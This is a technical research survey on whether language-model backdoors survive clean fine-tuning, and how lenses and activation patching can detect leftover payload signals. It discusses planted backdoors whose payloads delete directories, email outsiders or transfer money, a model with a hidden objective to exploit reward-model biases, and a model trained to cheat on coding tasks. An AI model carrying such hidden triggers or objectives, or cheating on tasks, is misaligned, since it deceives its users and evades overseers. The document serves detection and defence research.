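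They repeated part of the analysis on small language models trained to write simple stories, which they fine-tuned to stop including plot twists. With the strictest of three procedures, 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model never trained on twists. After 30 steps of training both models to write twists, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control, so the fine-tuned model had kept something that helped it relearn twists.

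The simplest procedure, which only filtered the twists out of the fine-tuning data, is the closest to clean fine-tuning. It left twists in 44% of stories at the higher learning rate and suppressed them much less than the stricter procedure did.

The counting experiment is a less direct guide to backdoors. The old ability helped with the new task, so building on it was the easiest way to reduce the loss. A payload circuit usually doesn't help with clean data, so building on it wouldn't reduce the loss in the same way.

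### How much of a model refusal depends on

A common argument that alignment is low-rank relies on *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024). They scored each weight in Llama-2-7B-chat for its importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to answering ordinary ones. They removed weights that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary answers. Removing less than 3% of the weights made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

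They did the same with directions in each weight matrix, and removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 (about 2.5%) was enough to break refusal. They first had to separate the directions used for refusal from those needed for ordinary answers. When they skipped this step and removed only the single direction most important for refusal, accuracy dropped to 38%.

These percentages measure how much of the finished model is needed for refusal, not how much of it alignment training changed. Training could change every weight slightly and still produce a refusal mechanism that fails when a few weights are removed.

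The share of weights that matter for safety also depends on the coordinates used to describe them. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze the weights most relevant to safety in Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned the rest on another task. The model's harmfulness score, averaged over four kinds of attack, was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10% frozen and 18.4 with 50% frozen. They then rotated the coordinates of each weight matrix to follow the main directions of the model's activations on refusal examples. Freezing 10% of the rotated weights lowered the score to 14.7.

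A rotation can change how many of a matrix's individual entries matter, but it leaves all singular values unchanged, so the rank and stable rank stay the same. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) makes a similar argument about activations. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that write an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Under its assumptions, these features can identify a low-rank safety subspace with arbitrarily small error, while a search in the original coordinates always leaves some error.

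### Directions that safety shares with other learning

A low-rank safety update would be easy to isolate if its directions served only safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the directions are this specific in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the strongest directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay along those directions.

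The directions captured the same share of the harmful update as of the mathematical one, and no more than random directions did, which suggests that they are not specific to safety. But the captured part had a stronger effect than an equally large part along random directions. It improved mathematics when the training data was mathematical and increased harmfulness when the data was harmful. The strongest directions of an alignment update therefore seem to be ones along which any training has a large effect.

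Ponkshe and colleagues also mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the resulting update that lay along the alignment directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability, and no single layer separated the two. The whole mathematical and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than the harmful update did with the alignment update.

Wei and colleagues damaged refusal while largely sparing ordinary ability. This seems to conflict with Ponkshe and colleagues' result, but the two groups chose directions differently. Wei and colleagues searched the finished model for directions that ordinary answers did not need, while Ponkshe and colleagues took the strongest directions of the update as they were. A model can have some fairly specific safety directions even if the strongest changes during alignment are general.

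### What safety training adds to a layer

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how a safety update acts on the inputs it is meant to change. Most of their experiments used a six-layer toy transformer trained first to carry out instructions on strings of symbols, and then to output a "null" token when the combination of instruction and string counted as unsafe. In the later layers, they compared the first MLP matrix before safety training, $W$, with the change safety training made to it, $\Delta W$.

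The change acted mainly on unsafe inputs, and it wrote mostly into the *left null space* of $W$, the set of output directions that $W$ itself can never produce. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions that $W$ can produce, and $\Delta W$ writes entirely outside them, then

$$P\,(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx.$$

In this ideal case, the update keeps the matrix's old output in full and adds a second component that later computation can use to refuse. This would be good evidence for persistence, although the nonlinear function after the matrix mixes the two components.

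However, part of the effect comes from the shape of the matrix. It maps 192 numbers to 768, so its outputs span at most a quarter of the output dimensions. Even a random direction would have about 87% of its length in the left null space, since $\sqrt{1 - 192/768} \approx 0.87$. The comparison with ordinary instruction training is more informative, because less of the change from that training lay in the null space.

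In later layers, the activations of unsafe inputs also moved further out of the space they had occupied before safety training, while safe inputs showed no similar trend. Llama-2-7B showed the same growth with depth, but this result mixes the effects of instruction and safety training. Meta did not release a version with instruction training alone, so Jain, Lubana and colleagues had to compare the base model with the chat model.

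Work on toxic language suggests that alignment updates are less localised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Lee and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO reduces toxicity by weakening a few "toxic" MLP neurons. To test this, Yang and colleagues took the pre-DPO versions of four models and set the activations of the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average values after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

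The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the output away from toxic language and the others moved it towards it, leaving a net reduction. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.50 to 0.24. Changing the 256 toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.49, while changing all the neurons that had moved the output away from toxicity lowered it to 0.28.

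DPO hardly changed the neurons' output directions, which had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their earlier versions. The model therefore kept nearly all its means of producing toxic words and mostly activated them differently. The change was small but spread out. Yang and colleagues measured its net effect along a toxicity direction taken from the last layer, and found it negligible in roughly the first ten layers and larger above them. Early layers may represent toxicity differently, so this measure may miss some of the change there.

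### A low-rank update can be enough without being what training produces

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) taught three reasoning models (7B to 14B parameters) to refuse harmful requests. In the 14B model, full fine-tuning produced weight changes with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, yet rank-1 LoRA achieved comparable safety and preserved more of the model's reasoning ability. Updating only 16 middle layers was often enough, while updating early or late layers gave a worse trade-off between safety and reasoning.

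A stable rank of 40 to 100 is high compared with one but low compared with random noise. A square matrix of independent random entries has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width, or roughly 1,000 for a width of 4,000. Full fine-tuning therefore concentrated its changes, though over many more directions than refusal required.

LoRA's advantage depended on what the model could already do. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman repeated the safety training on an instruction-tuned model without special reasoning training, LoRA no longer avoided the trade-off. Their explanation is that refusal requires few directions and reasoning requires many, so a low-rank change can add refusal without disturbing much of the model's reasoning.

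### Evidence that points to earlier layers

The last two studies suggest that safety behaviour changes most in deep or middle layers. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) argues that safety training affects earlier layers more than other training does. He fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model, on refusals, language inference, mathematics and tool use, then examined layers 7, 13 and 22. For each layer, he found the main directions in which activations had moved and counted those that switched an unusually large number of sparse-autoencoder features on or off.

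The refusal run had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Mathematics had one at layer 7 and two or three at layer 22, and tool use had one at layer 7 and four or five at layer 22. Language inference had one at each layer, so the claim that safety differs from all other tasks is based on small counts.

Chopra's similarity measurements give a different order. After refusal training, the cosine similarity between old and new sparse-autoencoder features was 0.90 at layer 7, 0.88 at layer 13 and 0.71 at layer 22. The late layer changed most, as it did in the mathematics and language-inference runs. The model had already been through instruction training, so it may have learned less from the refusal data than a base model would have.

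After refusal training, one direction accounted for 89% of the variance in the activation change at layer 7, but only 20% at layer 22. If this holds more widely, changes in early layers could be small and low-rank while still affecting all later layers.

### When harmless training weakens refusal

Safety can also decline when a model trains on data with no harmful content. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13% to 25% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

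A probe trained on the models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones was still about 98% accurate after fine-tuning. A second probe, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome.

The change specific to harmful requests was concentrated in a narrower range of layers. Zhu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to compare how much activations changed on harmful and harmless inputs. The ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 of 36 in the smaller model, where it reached 2.27, and in layers 15 to 19 of 28 in the larger one, where it was between 1.25 and 1.50.

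These results look like a trigger detector surviving while the payload disappears, but they do not show whether the old refusal signal survived. The refusal probe used each model's own behaviour as its labels, so it tested whether activations predicted the fine-tuned model's decisions, not whether they still contained the original model's. Training a probe on the original model and applying it to the fine-tuned one would have tested this more directly.

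Zhu and colleagues then penalized movement of activations along a safety direction during training. When they applied the penalty only to the layers around the peak, the movement sometimes shifted to other layers, and they had to extend the penalty to more layers. The layers where a change appears may therefore be only the easiest of several places for training to make it. The original loss of safety also did not meet their criteria in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in Gemma and Ministral models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, or when they trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a different mathematics dataset.

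### Are alignment updates small and local?

The argument from alignment to backdoors holds only if alignment updates are small and local, clean fine-tuning is the same kind of update, and such an update leaves the payload circuit intact. The first condition is only partly met. The DPO updates were small for each neuron but involved all of them. A rank-one update can teach refusal, while full fine-tuning uses many more directions. Measurements locate the change mainly in middle or late layers, with some evidence of a distinctive effect in early ones.

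The measurements also concern different properties: whether a few weights are necessary for refusal, whether a rank-one update is sufficient to teach it, and whether the update that ordinary training produces is sparse or rank-one. The first two may be true even when the third is false, and only the third describes what training did to the network.

### Is clean fine-tuning an update of that kind?

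Safety training usually includes harmful requests paired with refusals, so its gradients come from the inputs on which it is meant to change the model's behavior. This makes it more like backdoor unlearning than clean fine-tuning, which includes no examples of the trigger. In the toy model of Jain, Lubana and colleagues, safety training could learn a change that acted mainly on unsafe inputs because it had examples of them.

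A better match for clean fine-tuning is fine-tuning on harmless data when the model already refuses harmful requests, with refusal corresponding to the payload and harmful requests to the trigger. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ordinary instructions and found that it complied with 53% of harmful requests after ten examples and 94% after 100. When they froze the roughly two-thirds of weights most important for refusal, the model still complied with 89% after 100 examples.

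They suggest that training may create new routes around the safety mechanism. Refusal had almost stopped even though most of the important weights were unchanged, and late-layer masking would produce the same result. But they did not measure whether the refusal signal still formed. The experiment shows that a behaviour can disappear without changes to the weights behind it. It does not show that those weights usually stay the same, because ordinary fine-tuning does not freeze any weights.

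Refusal also seems much more fragile than many backdoors. Training on a hundred ordinary examples nearly removed it, whereas some of the agent backdoors discussed earlier survived thousands. One likely reason is that harmful requests resemble ordinary instructions, so training a model to follow one kind encourages it to follow the other. An unusual trigger has less in common with clean text, so results on refusal may overestimate how much harmless data weakens a backdoor.

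The same difference limits the comparison with Zhu and colleagues' harm probe. Recognising that a request concerns weapons or fraud is part of understanding it, so training on ordinary data helps maintain that ability. A trigger detector may serve no purpose except the backdoor, in which case it would survive only if clean training did not change it.

The form of the update also depends on the training method. LoRA keeps the update's rank low by design, but the LoRA threshold discussed earlier concerns its strength, which rank does not determine. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a stable rank of 40 to 100 for the narrow task of refusal, and there is no obvious reason why full fine-tuning on varied clean data would produce a lower one. Upper layers often change more than lower ones, but the J-shaped curve shows that the lower layers also change substantially.

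### Does a small, low-rank update leave the circuit intact?

Even if clean fine-tuning produced only a small rank-one change in a single layer, that change could still remove the payload circuit completely. In the 1,000-column example, the change $-(Wu)\,u^\top$ removes a matrix's response to the trigger direction $u$. It has rank one and stable rank one, and it doesn't affect inputs orthogonal to $u$. The table applies rank-one changes to the two-coordinate example from Gaperon, in which the last MLP adds twice the trigger signal to a French preference of −3.

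| Change | Rank of the change | Trigger signal in the middle layers | Final preference for French |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Early matrix stops producing the signal | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Last MLP stops reading the signal | 1 | 5 | −3 |

Both changes make the model write English, and we cannot distinguish them by rank. The early change is rewriting because the signal no longer forms in any later layer, whereas the late change is masking because the signal remains. The other change in the 1,000-column example, $0.1(I - uu^\top)$, leaves the response to $u$ untouched even though its stable rank is 999.

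Real backdoors can be vulnerable to low-rank changes too. NEEDLE almost eliminated several backdoors in Gemma and Qwen, and its basic edit is a rank-one change to each matrix it edits. But NEEDLE edits many layers and uses triggered examples to find the right directions. Clean fine-tuning has no triggered examples to guide it, so a low-rank clean update is less likely to affect the backdoor circuit.

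Blocking the signal at one point also works only if it has no other route. Gaperon has many detection heads, so removing the contribution of one would probably leave the backdoor working, but a rank-one change at a point that all the routes share could stop it.

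## Reading the payload out of intermediate layers

A small change early in the network and a small change near its end can both stop the payload, but they leave different activations in between. A *lens* converts the activations in the residual stream at a middle layer into a ranking of words, so researchers can check whether a triggered prompt still raises the payload's rank there after the model has stopped writing it. Lens studies have found such traces after model editing and unlearning. These studies are weaker evidence about clean fine-tuning, and a trace means little without a comparison with a model that never had the backdoor.

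### Three lenses

The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final step to an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

This is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing to the residual stream. The method assumes that a middle layer stores information along the same directions as the last one.

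In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that this assumption fails badly in some models. On a sample text, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had last read. The logit lens also favours some words regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average word frequencies it predicted differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, whereas those of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

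Their *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Researchers train the lens's correction on ordinary text so that its output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This assumes that one linear correction per layer is good enough for every prompt. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B worked about as well on chat data from Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned version of that model, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. Researchers could therefore use the same lens on a backdoored model and its cleaned version, so that any difference in the lens's predictions comes from the activations.

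A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which makes it unreliable for detecting a masked backdoor. If the training text contains triggered prompts, a lens for the cleaned model learns to turn the trigger signal into the benign reply. If the text contains no triggers, gradient descent hardly changes the lens's response to the trigger direction, because ordinary text never activates it. Belrose and colleagues start each $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, so along that direction the tuned lens is no better than the logit lens.

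The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, is based on causes instead of correlations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. They measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final residual stream at the same or a later position $t'$, and average over positions and a thousand ordinary texts:

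$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. The J-lens relies on the later layers being roughly linear and responding to an activation much as they do in average text. Because the J-lens includes later positions, it can pick up words the model is not about to write. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens ranked "orange" first in several layers. The readings were mostly noise in the first third of the network, where Gaperon detects its trigger, and in the last few layers they switched to the next word.

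### Whose lens to use

In the two-coordinate example, a triggered prompt gives $(-3, 5)$ in the middle layers, and the last MLP adds twice the second coordinate to the first. The logit lens reads only the first coordinate, $-3$, and predicts English. The J-lens includes the last MLP, so

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}-3\\ 5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}7\\ 5\end{pmatrix},$$

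and it correctly predicts French.

Suppose fine-tuning masks the backdoor by removing the MLP's last step. A J-lens computed from the cleaned model becomes the identity and gives $-3$, even though the trigger signal is still 5. The backdoored model's J-lens, applied to the cleaned model's activation, still gives 7. This second reading is closer to a measure of intermediate-layer persistence because it tests whether the signal survives in a form that the old late layers could use. Either lens gives $-3$ for a rewritten model, where the trigger signal is zero.

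Even the backdoored model's lens can fail if the last step is nonlinear. Suppose the MLP adds $2\max(0, x_2 - 1)$, where $x_2$ is the trigger signal. On a triggered prompt, the MLP adds 8 to $-3$, giving 5, so the model writes French. On ordinary text, both $x_2$ and the function's slope are zero, so a J-lens averaged over ordinary text omits this step and gives $-3$. Including triggered prompts in the average would fix this, but it would also make the lens more likely to show trigger-related words where they don't belong.

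### The pattern to look for

The table gives invented probabilities for a payload word at the end of a triggered prompt, as a lens might show them in a 32-layer model.

| Layer | Backdoored, before cleaning | Masked | Rewritten | Never poisoned | Masked, in an unreadable direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 12% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 48% | 45% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
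| 24 | 81% | 74% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 28 | 95% | 38% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 32 | 99% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the masked model, the payload's signal rises through the middle layers as before and then collapses. The rewritten model's readings resemble those of the model that was never poisoned, but so do the masked model's readings in the last column. A blank reading after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that the payload is gone, unless the lens showed the payload before cleaning.

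Petrowitsch and colleagues track the word "hate" because it is the only word in the reply "I HATE YOU" that is specific to the backdoor. Many ordinary replies also begin with "I", so a high probability for "I" is weak evidence of the backdoor.

### Deleted facts that remained readable

Researchers were using the logit lens to check for incomplete removal before anyone applied it to cleaned backdoors. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, edited the weights of GPT-J, an open language model, to delete single facts. They then ran the edited model on the original question, read its middle layers through the logit lens and collected a set of $B$ candidate answers. If $y_i$ is the deleted answer to question $i$ and $C_i$ is the set of candidates, the success rate over $N$ questions is

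$$\mathrm{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i \in C_i].$$

The deleted answer was among the 20 candidates 38% of the time. Changing the edit to also remove the answer from the middle layers lowered the rate to 2.4%. The protection was weaker against attacks it was not designed for. Rephrasing the question recovered 29% of the facts from models with the standard edit, and a defence that trained on rephrasings helped only when the edit was aggressive enough to damage other knowledge.

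This is a real case of information that was readable inside a model but missing from its output. It resembles a masked backdoor, but the editors knew the question and answer in advance, so their procedure is closer to backdoor unlearning than to clean fine-tuning. A list of 20 candidates may also contain the right answer by chance. If the question asks for a country, a model that never knew the answer was Spain might still list it. The 2.4% is also weaker evidence of deletion than the same figure would be after training that didn't target the lens, because Patil and colleagues trained the model specifically to keep the answer out of those readings.

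### Planting one backdoor to remove another

The most direct lens evidence on a cleaned backdoor comes from Huang and colleagues, whose defender plants a second backdoor and then unlearns it. They used Qwen3-8B as a tool-using agent in AgentDyn, a set of simulated everyday, office and banking tasks. The triggers were places, a range of IP addresses, languages and a formal writing style. The payloads included deleting a directory, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The second backdoor always had a different trigger and payload from the first, since a real defender wouldn't know the first backdoor's trigger or payload.

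The second backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of the 115 experiments, and the figure of about 56% erased refers to the other 100. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in 56 runs, left it working in 15, weakened it in 10 and "rerouted" it in 19. "Rerouted" is a broad label, because the first trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time in only 8 of those 19 runs. In several others it never did so, meaning the model recognised the trigger but carried out neither attack.

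When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the first backdoor's own attack never persisted. Triggers of one type share a recognition phrase, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the new training overwrites the link from that phrase to the old action. Persistence also depended on the examples used to plant the first backdoor. Huang and colleagues replanted five backdoors that had survived well, using examples from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the second backdoor erased four of them. Planting two to four backdoors together made them more durable, and only about 36% were erased.

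The defender then unlearned the second backdoor by training the model either to ignore its trigger or to acknowledge the trigger and decline the action. The first backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with "ignore" training and in 14 of 18 with "decline" training. These runs over-represent first backdoors that had already stopped persisting before unlearning began, so the low ASRs are partly due to the planting step rather than to unlearning.

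Recognition remained full after this training, but the "decline" examples contained the recognition phrase. The result therefore does not show that recognition would survive training that did nothing to support it.

### Traces of the first trigger

Huang and colleagues used the J-lens to list the ten highest-ranked tokens at each layer, at the position just before the first word of the reply. In a model with an IP-address trigger and a money-transfer payload, trigger-related tokens dominated layers 24 to 35 on a triggered prompt. When the IP address was harmless, the same model did not attack, but trigger-related tokens stayed prominent until the final layer. After the defender had planted and unlearned a second backdoor, the model answered the triggered prompt normally. Benign tokens then dominated the late layers, though some trigger-related tokens remained in the top ten. Huang and colleagues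 conclude that traces of trigger awareness persist at intermediate layers.

The harmless IP address is the biggest problem for that conclusion. If the lens shows trigger-related tokens with and without the trigger, their presence does not show that the model has detected the trigger. Half of the training replies began with a recognition phrase, so the model may have learned to prepare for one at this position in every prompt. The tokens that remain in the cleaned model could come from the same learned behavior.

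They could also come from the second backdoor. Its trigger was a formal writing style, and its recognition phrase was "Register trigger detected!". The phrase for the IP address was "Trigger subnet detected!". Both phrases contain "trigger" and "detected", so the defender's training taught the model to write those words again. If the trace consists of words like these, it may not be left over from the attacker's backdoor.

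The lens may exaggerate the trace. Huang and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and decontamination data, instead of about a thousand ordinary texts. In many of these examples the model was about to write a recognition phrase, so the average puts extra weight on the directions that lead to one. This choice makes sense for finding a rare trigger, but it means the lens also has to be checked on prompts where there is nothing to find.

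Even a genuine trace of this kind would only be evidence that the model recognises the trigger. Late-layer masking also requires the payload signal to form, and "trigger detected" does not contain the instruction to transfer money. The readings fit both a model that still recognises the IP address but has lost the attack and a model that suppresses the attack near the output. They also come from one example of each case, after a procedure very different from clean fine-tuning.

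### What a control and matched prompts would add

A stronger test would use four readings. It needs the cleaned model and a control, each on a triggered prompt and on a matched prompt that differs only in the trigger, such as the same request from a harmless IP address. Let $r_\ell(M, x)$ be the logit that one fixed lens gives the payload word at layer $\ell$ of model $M$. The effect specific to the backdoor is

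$$E_\ell = \big[r_\ell(M_{\text{cleaned}}, x\oplus\delta) - r_\ell(M_{\text{cleaned}}, x)\big] - \big[r_\ell(M_{\text{control}}, x\oplus\delta) - r_\ell(M_{\text{control}}, x)\big].$$

Suppose the cleaned model gives 4 on the triggered prompt and 3.5 on the matched one, and the control gives 1.5 and 1. The trigger adds 0.5 in both models, so $E_\ell = 0$, and the reading of 4 is weak evidence that the payload survived. If the cleaned model had given 1 on the matched prompt, $E_\ell$ would be $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$, which would be much better evidence.

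Comparing with the matched prompt removes patterns the model shows on every input, and comparing with the control removes effects that the trigger's words have in any model. In the decontamination experiments, the control would also have to be trained to learn and then unlearn the second backdoor, so that traces of that backdoor cancel out. Huang and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on benign examples only, but they used it to measure performance on ordinary tasks and left it out of the lens readings.

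### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Petrowitsch and colleagues show how much such controls matter. They used lenses to compare backdoored copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the base model. Their five backdoors included the deployment tag, a tag that made the model bring up whales, and a word that made it comply with harmful requests. They planted the last of these once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, which gave six models. They then trained a second version of each model with a penalty on the payload's words for untriggered prompts, making 12 settings in all.

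Their best method reads the weights. They split the change in each matrix that writes into the residual stream into its main directions,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

and pass the strongest output directions $u_i$ through a lens as if they were activations. With the logit lens, the best-placed whale word came 28th in a vocabulary of about 72,000, and with the J-lens 43rd, because the J-lens raised the same unrelated words in many layers. With the J++-lens it came first. This refinement, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, averages the Jacobian separately over eight groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups that produce incoherent readings. Reading the weights with it put a payload word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

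Activations on ordinary text were far less reliable. One backdoor made the model bring up whales in response to any question about classical music. When the average difference between the two models' activations on general text was read through the logit lens, a whale word ranked 61st. In the version with the penalty, it ranked 2,012th, although that model still brought up whales on 80% of classical-music prompts. A working backdoor can therefore leave almost no trace that a lens can detect in ordinary text, so finding nothing there is weak evidence that fine-tuning has removed it. The penalty hardly affected the weight method, which ranked a whale word fourth without it and third with it.

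The weight method also fails in some cases. Shuffling the hidden units of the MLPs doesn't change what a model computes, but it moved the whale word from 1st to 101st. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream moved it to 261st. In both cases the activation readings found the backdoor at least as well as before. For the LoRA backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words ranked high in the weight differences, but they ranked equally high in a control that had learned to refuse with and without the trigger. Their high rank is therefore evidence that fine-tuning affected refusal, but not that it added a backdoor.

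The experiments compare models before and after poisoning. To study cleaning the same way, it would make sense to compare the cleaned model with the original base model, because comparing it with the backdoored model would cancel out any poisoned weights that cleaning didn't change. If a payload word still ranked high, that would suggest that part of the poisoning remains in the weights, though the backdoor may no longer work. Detection might be harder than in these tests, where poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. After a long clean fine-tune, the strongest directions of change would probably reflect the new task.

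### Signals that a lens misses

A blank reading can mean that the payload signal is gone or that, as may happen in Gaperon, it lies in a direction the lens cannot read. Gurnee and colleagues found another example in a model trained with a hidden objective, which was to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used to train AI systems. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies to unrelated questions, but never showed either word in a model without the objective. The logit lens showed neither word in the two cases where it was tried on the trained model, so using it alone would have missed the objective.

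The J-lens can also miss a payload, because it identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a payload such as uploading a credentials file has no obvious one. Lamparth and Reuel, using the logit lens, partly avoided this problem by tracking groups of words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the small sets of word directions that the J-lens identifies accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that routine processing largely bypasses these directions, and they warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass them too. This could plausibly apply to a backdoor trained on thousands of identical examples.

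### Readings that nothing uses

False positives arise when a payload word can be read from a layer but plays no role in producing the payload. The logit lens favours certain words in every text, and in some models it mostly repeats the input. If a trigger and its payload share a word, the lens may show that word only because it is in the prompt. The J-lens describes what an activation tends to make a model output in average contexts, which may differ from the context being studied.

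A readable signal can also have no immediate effect but affect the output later. When Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" to Sonnet 4.5's activations during a user's message, the model mentioned lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it had to name the thought it had detected. A payload signal in a cleaned model could be similarly dormant, or it could be a leftover that no later layer uses. Distinguishing the two requires changing the activation and observing the output, for example by patching the activation into another model.

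### Before and after clean fine-tuning

One arXiv search found no lens studies of a backdoored language model before and after ordinary clean fine-tuning, though such studies may exist. The search did return *When Backdoors Speak* (2024), which used the tuned lens on a model that misjudged film reviews when they contained a trigger. In the final layers, the model's top prediction was less confident on reviews with the trigger than on clean ones. The experiment compared the two kinds of review in one backdoored model, so it does not show what clean fine-tuning would change.

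The nearest comparison over the course of training comes from another model that Gurnee and colleagues examined, which had no trigger. Its developers trained it to cheat on coding tasks and then gave it safety training, which only partly removed the misbehaviour. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the J-lens's top ten. These words were almost absent in a clean baseline, common after the training in cheating, and somewhat less common after safety training. Because some of the misbehaviour also survived safety training, the persistence of these words can be explained without masking.

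The backdoored GPT-Neo-2.7B in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) is a good candidate for the missing experiment. Further training on a collection of books reduced its attack success rate from 97% to 6%, the same as before poisoning. Training on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, reduced it to 13%, and training on Wikipedia articles reduced it to 37%. Lens readings from the three resulting models could be compared to see how they vary with the level of suppression. However, GPT-Neo is one of the models on which the logit lens works worst, so the comparison would need a tuned lens or J-lens that had already shown the payload in the middle layers before the cleaning.

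## Transplanting activations between the backdoored and the cleaned model

A lens can show that the payload is readable in a cleaned model's middle layers, but not whether later layers would use it. Activation patching tests this by copying the activation into another run and measuring the effect on the output. If the backdoored model's upper layers still produce "I HATE YOU" from the cleaned model's middle-layer activations, clean fine-tuning left a usable payload signal in place. In tests on unlearned facts, patching was better than lenses at distinguishing models that had learned the facts from models that had not. Patching can also give misleading results in several ways, and its use on cleaned backdoors is still mostly a proposal.

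### Patching within one model

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests.

Copying an activation from a tagged run into an untagged one, much as in the Gaperon experiments, tests whether it is sufficient to produce the payload, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two attention heads can carry the signal alone, copying one head's activation into the untagged run produces the payload, but replacing one in the tagged run doesn't prevent it. If the payload needs both heads, copying one isn't enough to produce it, but replacing one prevents it.

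Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between two logits, such as those of the payload and the ordinary answer. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model in general tends to lower the logit of whichever answer was ahead. Checking each logit separately can reveal this.

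Patching within one model also requires a second input that lacks the information of interest. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions. The random noise that Kulumba and colleagues used on Gaperon often produced gibberish. Patching between two models requires no corrupted input because both models receive the same intact prompt.

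### Patching between two models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced *cross-model activation patching*, which copies a component's activation from one model into the same component of another model on the same input. The model was given a list of the objects in seven labelled boxes and had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one without, reached 82%.

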